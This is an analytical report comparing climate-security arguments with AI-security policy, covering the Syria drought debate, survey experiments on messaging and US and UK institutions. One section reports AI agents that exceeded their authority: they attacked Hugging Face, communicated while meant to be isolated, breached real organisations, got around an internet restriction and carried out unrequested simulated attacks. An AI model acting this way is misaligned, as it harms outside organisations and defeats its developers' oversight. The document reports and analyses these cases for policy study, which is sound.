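*The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus*, a review by Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues (2023), summarises 25 articles on the subject, including the replies to Selby. Kelley and colleagues replied that the drying was outside the range of natural variation and that the drought had triggered the collapse of farming. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, objected that Selby's group had defined drought only by rainfall and ignored groundwater, temperature and soil moisture. Cullen Hendrix, a political scientist, mostly welcomed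 the critique but feared that people who reject climate science would use it.

In a later article described by Angermayr and colleagues, Ash and Obradovich tested the migration claim with satellite images, using the brightness of towns at night as a rough sign of where people had moved. Protests were more common in the areas that drought had affected less, so hardship on the farms did not lead directly to unrest there. But Sunni Arab areas that grew brighter between 2005 and 2010 had a higher risk of protest, which fits the idea that newcomers added to existing grievances. The broader association between brightness and protest disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors.

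The drought very probably increased migration, though by much less than politicians said. Researchers still dispute whether emissions made the drought worse, and the link between the migrants and the uprising remains weak. Syria was therefore a poor leading example for climate security, as was the earlier war in Darfur, in western Sudan. Commentators had called that war the first climate war until critics showed that no drought had directly preceded it.

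### Why a multiplier is hard to test

Both examples suffer from selection bias. Someone who starts with a war and looks backwards will often find a drought, because droughts are common in the countries where civil wars happen. It is more useful to compare these cases with places that had the drought but no war. The same dry years affected south-eastern Turkey and were even more severe in parts of northern Iraq. Marwa Daoudy, whose work is in the 2023 review, compares Syria and Sudan with Morocco, where the government supported small farmers through a drought and avoided the worst consequences. Mach and colleagues found the same bias across the field. Researchers had mostly studied places where bad weather came before violence and had seldom looked at those that stayed peaceful.

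The "threat multiplier" claim is also hard to test because it is about two things acting together. Suppose drought doubles the risk of civil war everywhere. In a stable country the yearly risk might rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and in a fragile one from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost all the additional wars would happen in fragile countries. To check this, researchers have to compare fragile and stable countries, each with and without drought. Civil wars are rare, so some of those groups will contain very few of them.

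Researchers also can't treat fragility as fixed. Drought may cause conflict by making people poor, in which case a calculation that holds income constant will hide part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Hsiang and colleagues call this a "bad control" and excluded results that depended on it. They found that poorer populations seemed to respond more strongly to the weather, which is some support for the multiplier idea, but their main figures are averages and do not test it.

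Advocates can also fall back on a claim that no evidence could contradict. Selby's group found that writers variously called climate the spark of the Syrian war, its primary cause, a substantial factor, or just a contributing one, sometimes within the same article. Even if critics disprove the stronger versions, nobody can show that drought contributed nothing at all. Officials can therefore safely call climate a contributing factor, but that gives them little help in deciding how much money to move from one danger to another.

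### What AI could do for hostile users

Evidence on AI misuse should in principle be cleaner than any evidence in climate security, because researchers can give an AI system to some people and withhold it from others, while they have no control over which countries suffer a drought. They can also run the same model through the same test many times.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models had done better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. It also estimated that the length of the tasks AI could complete fairly reliably was doubling about every four months. A model that can carry out long attacks by itself would let a criminal with little skill attempt attacks that once took a trained team. But the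 tests measure only ability, not how many criminals would use it or how well a company with alert defenders would resist. Developers also add filters to the versions they release, so a result from an unfiltered model indicates what the model could do if it were stolen or carelessly released, not what every customer can do with it.

The evidence is weaker for biology. The only randomized trial to put novices in a laboratory, with and without AI help, found no significant difference in its primary result. This counts against the idea that chatbots from mid-2025 could turn an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker, though the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial of the much stronger models of 2026.

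The trial's participants were also beginners, who may not be the people to worry about most. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the developer Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but if it is right, the danger comes more from organised groups with money and trained staff than from a lone amateur.

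### Agents that exceeded their authority

Some of the most important evidence from 2026 involved no hostile user. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the cyber skills of these agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and had not authorised them to break into another company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were the likely attackers.

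METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

This was a loss of control, since OpenAI neither intended the attack nor stopped it while it was happening, but it was limited, because OpenAI contained the agents once it knew. The agents were already looking for weaknesses because OpenAI had given them a hacking test, and trying to score well is different from planning to escape human authority for good. The number of agents involved makes the attack harder to dismiss as one program's odd mistake.

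There were other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had set up those tests incorrectly, so the failure was partly human. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

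These incidents have the same weakness as the Syrian example, since they got attention because something went wrong. Outsiders do not know how many similar tests ended without trouble, or how many failures the companies missed. The UK institute's tests partly make up for this because they counted all runs, including those without an attack. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, before its release and without its cyber filters. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the tests were only simulations, but the result makes it less likely that the July attack was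 a freak event.

Screening customers would not have stopped the agents in July, because they belonged to the developer and were running inside its own test. Better isolation, closer monitoring or delaying the test might have stopped them. A minister who read only the headlines about these tests might treat them all as a cyber security problem and ask developers to screen their customers.

The evidence offers less support for the view that the main danger is a rival state getting ahead. The tests measure what a model can do, whoever owns it. A hostile government could use a model that is good at cyberattacks, and might gain from having it first. But to show that a rival's lead was the greater danger, someone would need to compare the capabilities of the two countries' systems and give reasons to expect the rival to use its advantage to cause serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face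 came from one of the leading American developers, and a longer American lead would not have stopped them.

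## How people respond to security messages in experiments

The strength of the evidence for a warning does not by itself determine whether the warning persuades people. Researchers study persuasion with survey experiments, randomly assigning people to read different messages and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages probably caused the difference. The history of the Pentagon's climate policy offers no such comparison, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2007 if the argument had been different.

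### The article that angered doubters

In December 2010 Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz showed 1,127 Americans one of three news articles about climate change. Each article described the dangers of climate change and the benefits of acting on it, but one emphasised the environment, another public health and another national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The researchers had already sorted the readers into six groups by their views on climate change, from the "Alarmed", who were the most worried, to the "Dismissive", who rejected the idea that it was a problem.

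After the researchers adjusted for people's existing views, the security article produced the most anger and the least hope, while the health article produced the least anger and the most hope. The angriest readers of the security article were the Dismissive and the "Doubtful", who leaned conservative and whom many advocates had hoped it would win over. The two sentences that angered them most were both about security, and one cited the Pentagon's latest defence review, which had called global warming a key issue.

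Myers and colleagues (2012) suggested that doubters may have resented an attempt to link climate change to something they cared about, or may simply not have believed the article. Only about fifty Dismissive and sixty Doubtful people read the security version, so the results for those groups are imprecise. Anger is also hard to interpret, because the Alarmed, too, reacted most angrily to the security article, presumably because they were angry about the danger. The health article's most popular sentence was about towns where it is easier to walk and cycle, which may have cheered people up for reasons unrelated to health.

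"National security" can also refer to several different arguments. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry compared three of them and found that an argument about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect. It moved Republicans in the intended direction and Democrats in the opposite one. CNA's retired officers had also used this argument, but it has a weakness as a case for cutting emissions, because drilling for more oil at home also reduces dependence on foreign suppliers.

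### What a general adds

Myers and colleagues suspected that the messenger might matter as much as the message. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested this in July 2018 with 1,850 people from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks. Each person read either a security message about migration and conflicts over land and water that could lead to war, or an environmental message about coastal flooding, drought and wildfires. Both messages called for more renewable energy and better energy efficiency.

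The researchers attributed each message to military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or "some groups". The wording otherwise stayed the same, so any difference between a named source and "some groups" comes from the messenger. Attributing a message to military leaders increased belief that climate change threatens national security, whichever message it was. But attributing the security message to them did not detectably change support for laws to promote renewable energy or belief that climate change is happening.

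The experiment also allows a comparison of the two messages. The averages below are for Republicans only, and each is Bolsen and colleagues' baseline score plus their estimated effect.

| What Republicans read | Perceived threat to national security (1 to 5) | Support for renewable energy laws (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental message from "some groups" | 2.48 | 4.76 |
| Environmental message from military leaders | 2.61 | 4.92 |
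| Environmental message from Republican leaders | 2.66 | 5.27 |
| Security message from "some groups" | 2.09 | 4.55 |
| Security message from military leaders | 2.56 | 4.68 |
| Security message from Republican leaders | 2.31 | 4.73 |

When neither message named a source, the security message did slightly worse than the environmental one, even on the question about national security. Attributing the security message to military leaders raised its score on that question by 0.47 points, but only to about the level of the anonymous environmental message. Among Republicans, support for new laws was highest in the group that read an environmental message from Republican leaders. The groups averaged fewer than sixty Republicans each, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. Democrats' support for the laws was already about 6.4 out of 7, so no message could raise it much.

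Chance could explain many of the significant results in this experiment because it involved so many comparisons. Among Republicans, Bolsen and colleagues estimated 56 messenger effects and marked 14 as significant at their loosest threshold. Chance alone would be expected to produce about 11. The effect of military leaders on the perceived security threat is more credible than most of the others, because the researchers had predicted it for the security message and it appeared in both parties.

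Some messengers seem to have done harm. When climate scientists delivered the security message, support for the laws fell across the whole sample. When Democratic leaders delivered the environmental message, Republicans became more likely to call climate change a hoax. Bolsen and colleagues think that Republican and military leaders may have been persuasive partly because people didn't expect them to say such things. If so, generals might become less persuasive once they talk about climate change regularly.

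*A Call to Arms for Climate Change?* (2020), based on another large survey experiment, also found that conservatives expressed more concern when members of the armed forces presented climate change as a security problem. *New Research Shows Importance of Military Personnel Communicating the Risks* (Kodack, 2020) reports that enlisted personnel who gave personal messages could persuade sceptics even better than senior leaders. CNA's retired generals and admirals suited a report for policymakers but may not have been the best choice for the public.

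### Why new arguments change few opinions

Concern helps a campaigner less if it does not increase support for policy. In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested whether different justifications for climate policy increased support for it, using two experiments with 1,664 Americans. The justifications were reduced climate risks, new technology and jobs, stronger communities and, in one version, better health. They did not test national security, so their results bear on it only indirectly.

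None of the new arguments had a statistically significant effect on support for policy, intentions to change personal behaviour, or willingness to campaign and take part as citizens. Sceptics did not respond to them either; some of the estimates for this group were negative, but these could have been due to chance. The result for the health argument is the most informative because that argument had inspired hope in the earlier experiment. People may feel more hopeful after reading about cleaner air and safer streets without becoming more supportive of new laws.

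Bernauer and McGrath reused much of the wording from a 2012 study that found an effect among people who denied climate change, but they could not reproduce that effect. They admit that other wording, pictures or a different sample might have worked. But they think the main obstacle is that people have already heard many arguments about climate change before the experiment, and have mostly settled their views according to their politics and the people around them. They also suspect that researchers often leave experiments that find no effect unpublished, which would make reframing look more effective than it is.

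They advised keeping climate risk as the main argument, since time, money and public attention are limited. That seems sensible for the general public, but it applies less well to a subject most people have only recently begun to think about, where a new argument might still change minds.

### Messages about an AI race

In 2019, Zhang and Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research group that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which every participant read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three short additions, printed in full in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

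The nationalist text argued that America should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The text on war risks warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The text on common humanity repeated the same warning but ended by quoting Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, if managed properly, could do good for the world.

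Zhang and Dafoe then asked about two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some advantages. The percentages below include people who agreed or disagreed either strongly or somewhat.

| Text | Agreed with military investment | Disagreed with military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
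|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% |
| War risks | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% |

Only the text on war risks had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. The chapter reports a fall of 27 per cent, probably meaning the relative fall in the average answer, which went from about 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. GovAI's *Executive summary* more fairly describes the effect as a slight decrease.

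Everyone in the experiment, including the people who got no additional text, had just read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding nationalism to a race that readers already had in mind, not the effect of mentioning the race in the first place, and it does not show that nationalist messages about AI are harmless. Many readers may also have believed that China was strong. In a separate part of the survey, 53 per cent of those who rated China's AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 per cent of those who rated America's.

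The one significant result also needs some caution. The war-risk and common-humanity texts contained the same paragraph about accidents and loss of control, but only the war-risk text changed opinions about military investment. Perhaps Musk's talk of world war was more alarming, or Hawking's hopeful ending softened the warning. The result could also be due to chance, since the experiment made six comparisons.

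People also did not treat the two policies as alternatives, even though the questions mentioned the possible drawbacks of each. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, where −1 would mean that the more someone favoured one policy, the less they favoured the other. The correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.12, among those who read about war risks. A politician could therefore win public approval for both an AI arms programme and talks with China without anyone having to decide what to do if the programme ruined the talks.

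A military messenger might well be persuasive about AI. In the same survey, 49 per cent of people had at least a fair amount of confidence in the armed forces to develop AI in the public interest, about the same as for university researchers and well above the 30 per cent for the civilian government. But trusting the armed forces to develop a technology is different from trusting their warnings about it, and Zhang and Dafoe did not test a general as the messenger.

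Few recent experiments seem to vary a message about China and measure support for AI policy. The closest is probably *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, including China. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary policies whose features vary at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international to national regulation. Their preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

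That last result suggests that people don't automatically want national control when the subject is military, which is encouraging for anyone who wants states to cooperate. But the experiment varied the policies, not the arguments for them. Someone who likes an international agreement in the abstract might change their mind after a minister warns that China will cheat.

### What polls add

Polls show what people already think when they hear a message, but not whether it changes their minds. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than did not. In March 2025, a majority of the 2,299 registered voters the firm surveyed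 also preferred stricter rules at home, even if this made American companies somewhat less competitive.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar preference. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, had an interest in the result because it is a coalition of creative organisations that wants responsible AI use and protection for artists' work.

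Support for the AI race looks stronger when people don't have to give anything up for it. RAND, an American research organisation, asked people to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view that the country was in a race. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said it was important for the US to be the AI leader. These answers are compatible with the demand for stricter rules, since people can want both when they don't have to choose.

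A partisan American poll by America's New Majority Project came close to testing a China message. It asked people how fast the country should develop AI, asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then repeated the first question. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points, but only to 33 per cent. The poll had no comparison group that answered the question twice without the warning, and some people may have guessed what the pollster wanted.

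In the same poll, 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. An advocate of cooperation would probably have to explain how inspectors could detect cheating. None of the texts in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment explained this.

### From a survey to a minister's office

All these experiments differ from politics in ways that affect their results. People usually read one short text and answered questions right away, while campaigners repeat an argument for years. Repetition might strengthen a small effect, or people might forget the message within a week. People can also agree with something in a survey without giving anything up. A person who supports renewable energy on a seven-point scale may still vote against the candidate who would raise fuel prices to pay for it.

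The main experiments also left out opposing messages. When a general warns about climate change in public, someone usually disputes the warning. Bolsen and colleagues cite several studies in which messages casting doubt on climate science weakened the effect of otherwise persuasive information. Testing a security message on its own may therefore overstate its effect in public debate.

The most serious limitation is that the participants were members of the public, while much climate-security advocacy was aimed at officials and legislators. An official has a budget to defend, works with other specialists and may have the power to act. Also, when a Republican Congress asked for a list of vulnerable bases in 2017, it was agreeing to something much easier to accept than the energy laws in the experiment. The experiments are better evidence about whether security language can win elections than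 about whether it can persuade a defence committee.

For AI, a useful experiment would start with a comparison group that reads nothing about China or a race. Other groups would read about hostile misuse, a rival's lead or loss of control, and the researchers would separately vary whether the text described a danger to the nation or to humanity. They would also vary the messenger, so that the same warning came from an officer, a scientist or the head of an AI company. Half the participants would then read a reply from an opponent. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, gives a reason to repeat the experiment abroad. Its hypothesis was that trust in major powers would matter most where relations with those powers were part of the immediate security situation, as in Taiwan.

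Researchers would then have to ask about each policy separately, because a general question about "AI security" mixes them together. They could ask about compulsory tests before release, delays after a failed test, spending on military AI and shared safety rules with China. They should also ask what people would give up for each, and repeat the questions a month later. Separate questions would let researchers tell whether a message about China raised support for both testing and military spending, or only for military spending.

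Such an experiment would need many more people than the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no question, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here *p* is the share who would agree without the message, and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting. The other numbers are set for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If half of people already agree, detecting a change of five percentage points takes about 1,570 people in each group. Zhang and Dafoe had about 500 in each group, so they could reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more.

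Researchers could never recruit that many defence officials, but they could run a simpler experiment with legislative staff. They could send randomly chosen offices one of two accurate briefings on the same AI incident, one emphasising competition with China and the other the developer's loss of control. They could then offer every office the same choice of follow-up meetings, and record how many asked to discuss safety tests and how many asked to discuss China.

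## How AI risk entered national-security policy and what access it brought

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on officials, but advocates have been making security arguments about AI to governments for several years. Part of the US security establishment was interested in AI before most of these advocates arrived. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in its 2019 report. Of the labels they attached to passages in that report, 10.7 per cent marked militarization and 3.3 per cent marked regulation. For President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. The commission already saw AI as a contest with a rival state, so people who feared losing control of AI had to add their concern to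 the existing one about China.

### Two strategies for superintelligence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on keeping very advanced AI under control, published *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. He argued that AI could then speed up its own improvement and quickly reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He also thought AI companies guarded their discoveries so badly that China could steal them, and that no start-up was fit to manage superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 through a programme he called "the Project".

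Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization. It presents the "free world" as needing protection, with the United States as its representative and China as the main threat. But Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously and used it as a reason to win. He argued that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend some of that time making their systems safe, which they could not do with a two-month lead. People who feared AI and people who feared China could therefore support the same programme, an alliance that Gideon Futerman attacked in *Against Aschenbrenner*.

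Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. This resembles Aschenbrenner's Project, but the commission's job is to study rivalry with China, so it had little need for him to suggest a race. It also recommended moving fast without setting aside time for safety work.

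*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells data and tests to developers. The three expected China to notice such a project and act before it succeeded. They argued that a state has a reason to sabotage a rival's work if it sees that rival close to gaining a decisive advantage or losing control of its own system. It could begin with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none should risk a bid for dominance. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also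 called for governments to track advanced chips, keep model files away from terrorists and make more chips at home.

Their strategy covers misuse, rivalry and loss of control together, and it relies on each state's fear for its own safety to protect everyone. Two of the three writers already had access when they published it. Schmidt had chaired the commission, and Scale had announced a partnership with the US government's AI testing institute the month before, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partnership's first test, DualChem, appeared in October 2026, after Wang had moved to Meta. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which generally answered half the questions correctly. The models often identified a question as risky but still answered it. Scale got this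 role through its ability to build tests, not through a theory of deterrence.

### People on the inside

Other organisations sent staff into government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much of the research on AI safety. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. He later worked on technology and security in Biden's White House, then became head of RAND. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received money from the same foundation, pays for fellows with technical training to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, including the Pentagon. In 2023 Politico reported on critics who thought these fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms already happening.

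A Paris School scholar would expect these posts to have more effect than any essay, but it is hard to tell what the fellows changed because they do not publish their advice. Even CSET, which began with this foundation's money, devoted much of its early research to China and the supply of chips.

### What a weapons laboratory knows

The best argument for working with security institutions is that they have classified knowledge needed to test AI models for some dangerous abilities. This argument does not depend on anyone's forecast. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon can question the model, but it cannot check the answers because the correct ones are classified. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, can check them. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with this agency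 to build a filter that separates alarming nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's homework.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, likewise knows more about serious hacking than a new regulator could learn in several years. Its staff can test a dangerous AI ability in secret, while a civilian body that published its methods might teach them to criminals.

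Security institutions also have political standing that civilian regulators lack, as the 2017 request for a list of vulnerable bases showed. A new AI regulator would need a law, a budget and staff with security clearances before it could do much, and the NSA already has all three.

The argument is strong for misuse but weaker for loss of control, because the people who know most about why a model acts against its developer's instructions work for the developers and a few research groups, and rarely in weapons laboratories. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from criticizing a badly designed test.

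### Biden's memorandum

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI followed in October. It described dangers to the nation: foreign spies might steal from AI companies, users might seek help with cyberattacks or weapons, and AI systems might take harmful actions on their own. Biden made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and told the NSA and the Energy Department to run classified tests in their own fields. He also told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, though an accompanying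 framework ruled out some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A month later, the institute set up a task force with several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, to share what they knew.

By the end of 2024 the institute had agreements with two leading developers and a route to classified expertise. The memorandum provided only the route to expertise, since the companies had signed two months before it was issued. It also did not require any company to hand over a model.

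Biden's 2023 executive order had been stricter. It used the Defense Production Act, which he had also used for heat pumps, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such reporting is standard in aviation and medicine and does not need securitization. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### From Safety to Security in Britain

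In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, reported in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute would now concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which have a clear perpetrator, and would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. The group objected that AI could also do great harm by malfunctioning, for example while running a power grid. It compared the new approach to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

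The institute dropped its work on bias but kept studying loss of control. Wæver and Deudney would have expected a security institution to look for a perpetrator, but the fear that the institute would study only misuse turned out to be wrong. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In 2026 it measured how often GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for.

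The institute also had access to the intelligence agencies before it took the new name. It began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board.

### One American centre, three names

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept it as the main subject of the centre's tests, which were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden dangers in foreign models. That autumn the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security label probably helped the testing survive under an administration that disliked the word "safety".

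It did much less for the centre's staff and budget. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

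Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration would alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The Pentagon's climate request for 2024 was about five hundred times the centre's yearly budget. American security institutions do spend a great deal on AI, but mostly to use it. The Pentagon, for example, asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026.

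On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). By November the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The Action Plan and the threat assessment

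The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In it, Trump called American dominance in technology a national-security imperative, so the thing to protect was the country's lead. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Advocates who feared loss of control still had some reason to be pleased, because the plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and that the government prepare for AI incidents as it does for cyberattacks.

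The U.S. Intelligence Community gave AI about a page in its March 2026 threat assessment. According to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, this edition was the first with a section devoted to technology, and it treated AI as a force multiplier for adversaries. The phrase resembles CNA's "threat multiplier", but it describes a tool that an enemy uses, whereas a drought multiplies dangers without anyone directing it.

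According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies described China as the most capable competitor and reported that AI had influenced the choice of targets in recent wars. They also warned that autonomous systems need careful engineering before armed forces deploy them widely. This warning comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it concerns weapons more than AI companies' ordinary products.

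In the 2024 assessment, the intelligence agencies expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and warned about fake content. In 2026, the assessment and the intelligence chiefs' presentation of it to the Senate included little about AI's role in disinformation, election interference or the growth of autocracy. Defense One links this to the administration's wider dismantling of work against misinformation.

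### A classified standard

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told security officials to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The scheme is voluntary, and the government may ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed a framework for testing advanced models but did not publish the document, the measures or a starting date, according to Sherri Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

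Advocates had long wanted early access from security institutions, and it goes to people who understand hacking. But the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outsider can catch a technical error. It also notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, which matters commercially because those companies see the best models first.

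The Federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres have secure buildings and expert staff. They depend on government sponsors for money, not on AI developers, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the Pentagon. Their checks would add time and cost, but would let a second group of experts look for mistakes without exposing the secrets.

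The tests also leave a gap, because they measure cyber ability and not whether a model follows its instructions. A threshold for hacking skill might miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but inclined to ignore them, even though it would catch an obedient model that hacks well.

### The accord and the Force

The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models made it much harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the pace of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

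He still invited the companies to the White House. On 29 September their executives signed an accord, promising to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Those are sensible promises about loss of control, a danger that comes from the signatories' own products. But the accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that no one can enforce it in court.

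Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" with a different emphasis. Its main task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Jay Clayton, who succeeded Gabbard as Director of National Intelligence in August, leads it. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of them runs CAISSI, the centre that tests models.

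Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" because coming second would increase the risks "particularly from our adversaries". He has also called AI an opportunity and a threat. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* observes that the administration does not present the Force as a conventional regulator. The Force must review how companies and agencies report breaches and other failures, and propose better responses under existing law. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

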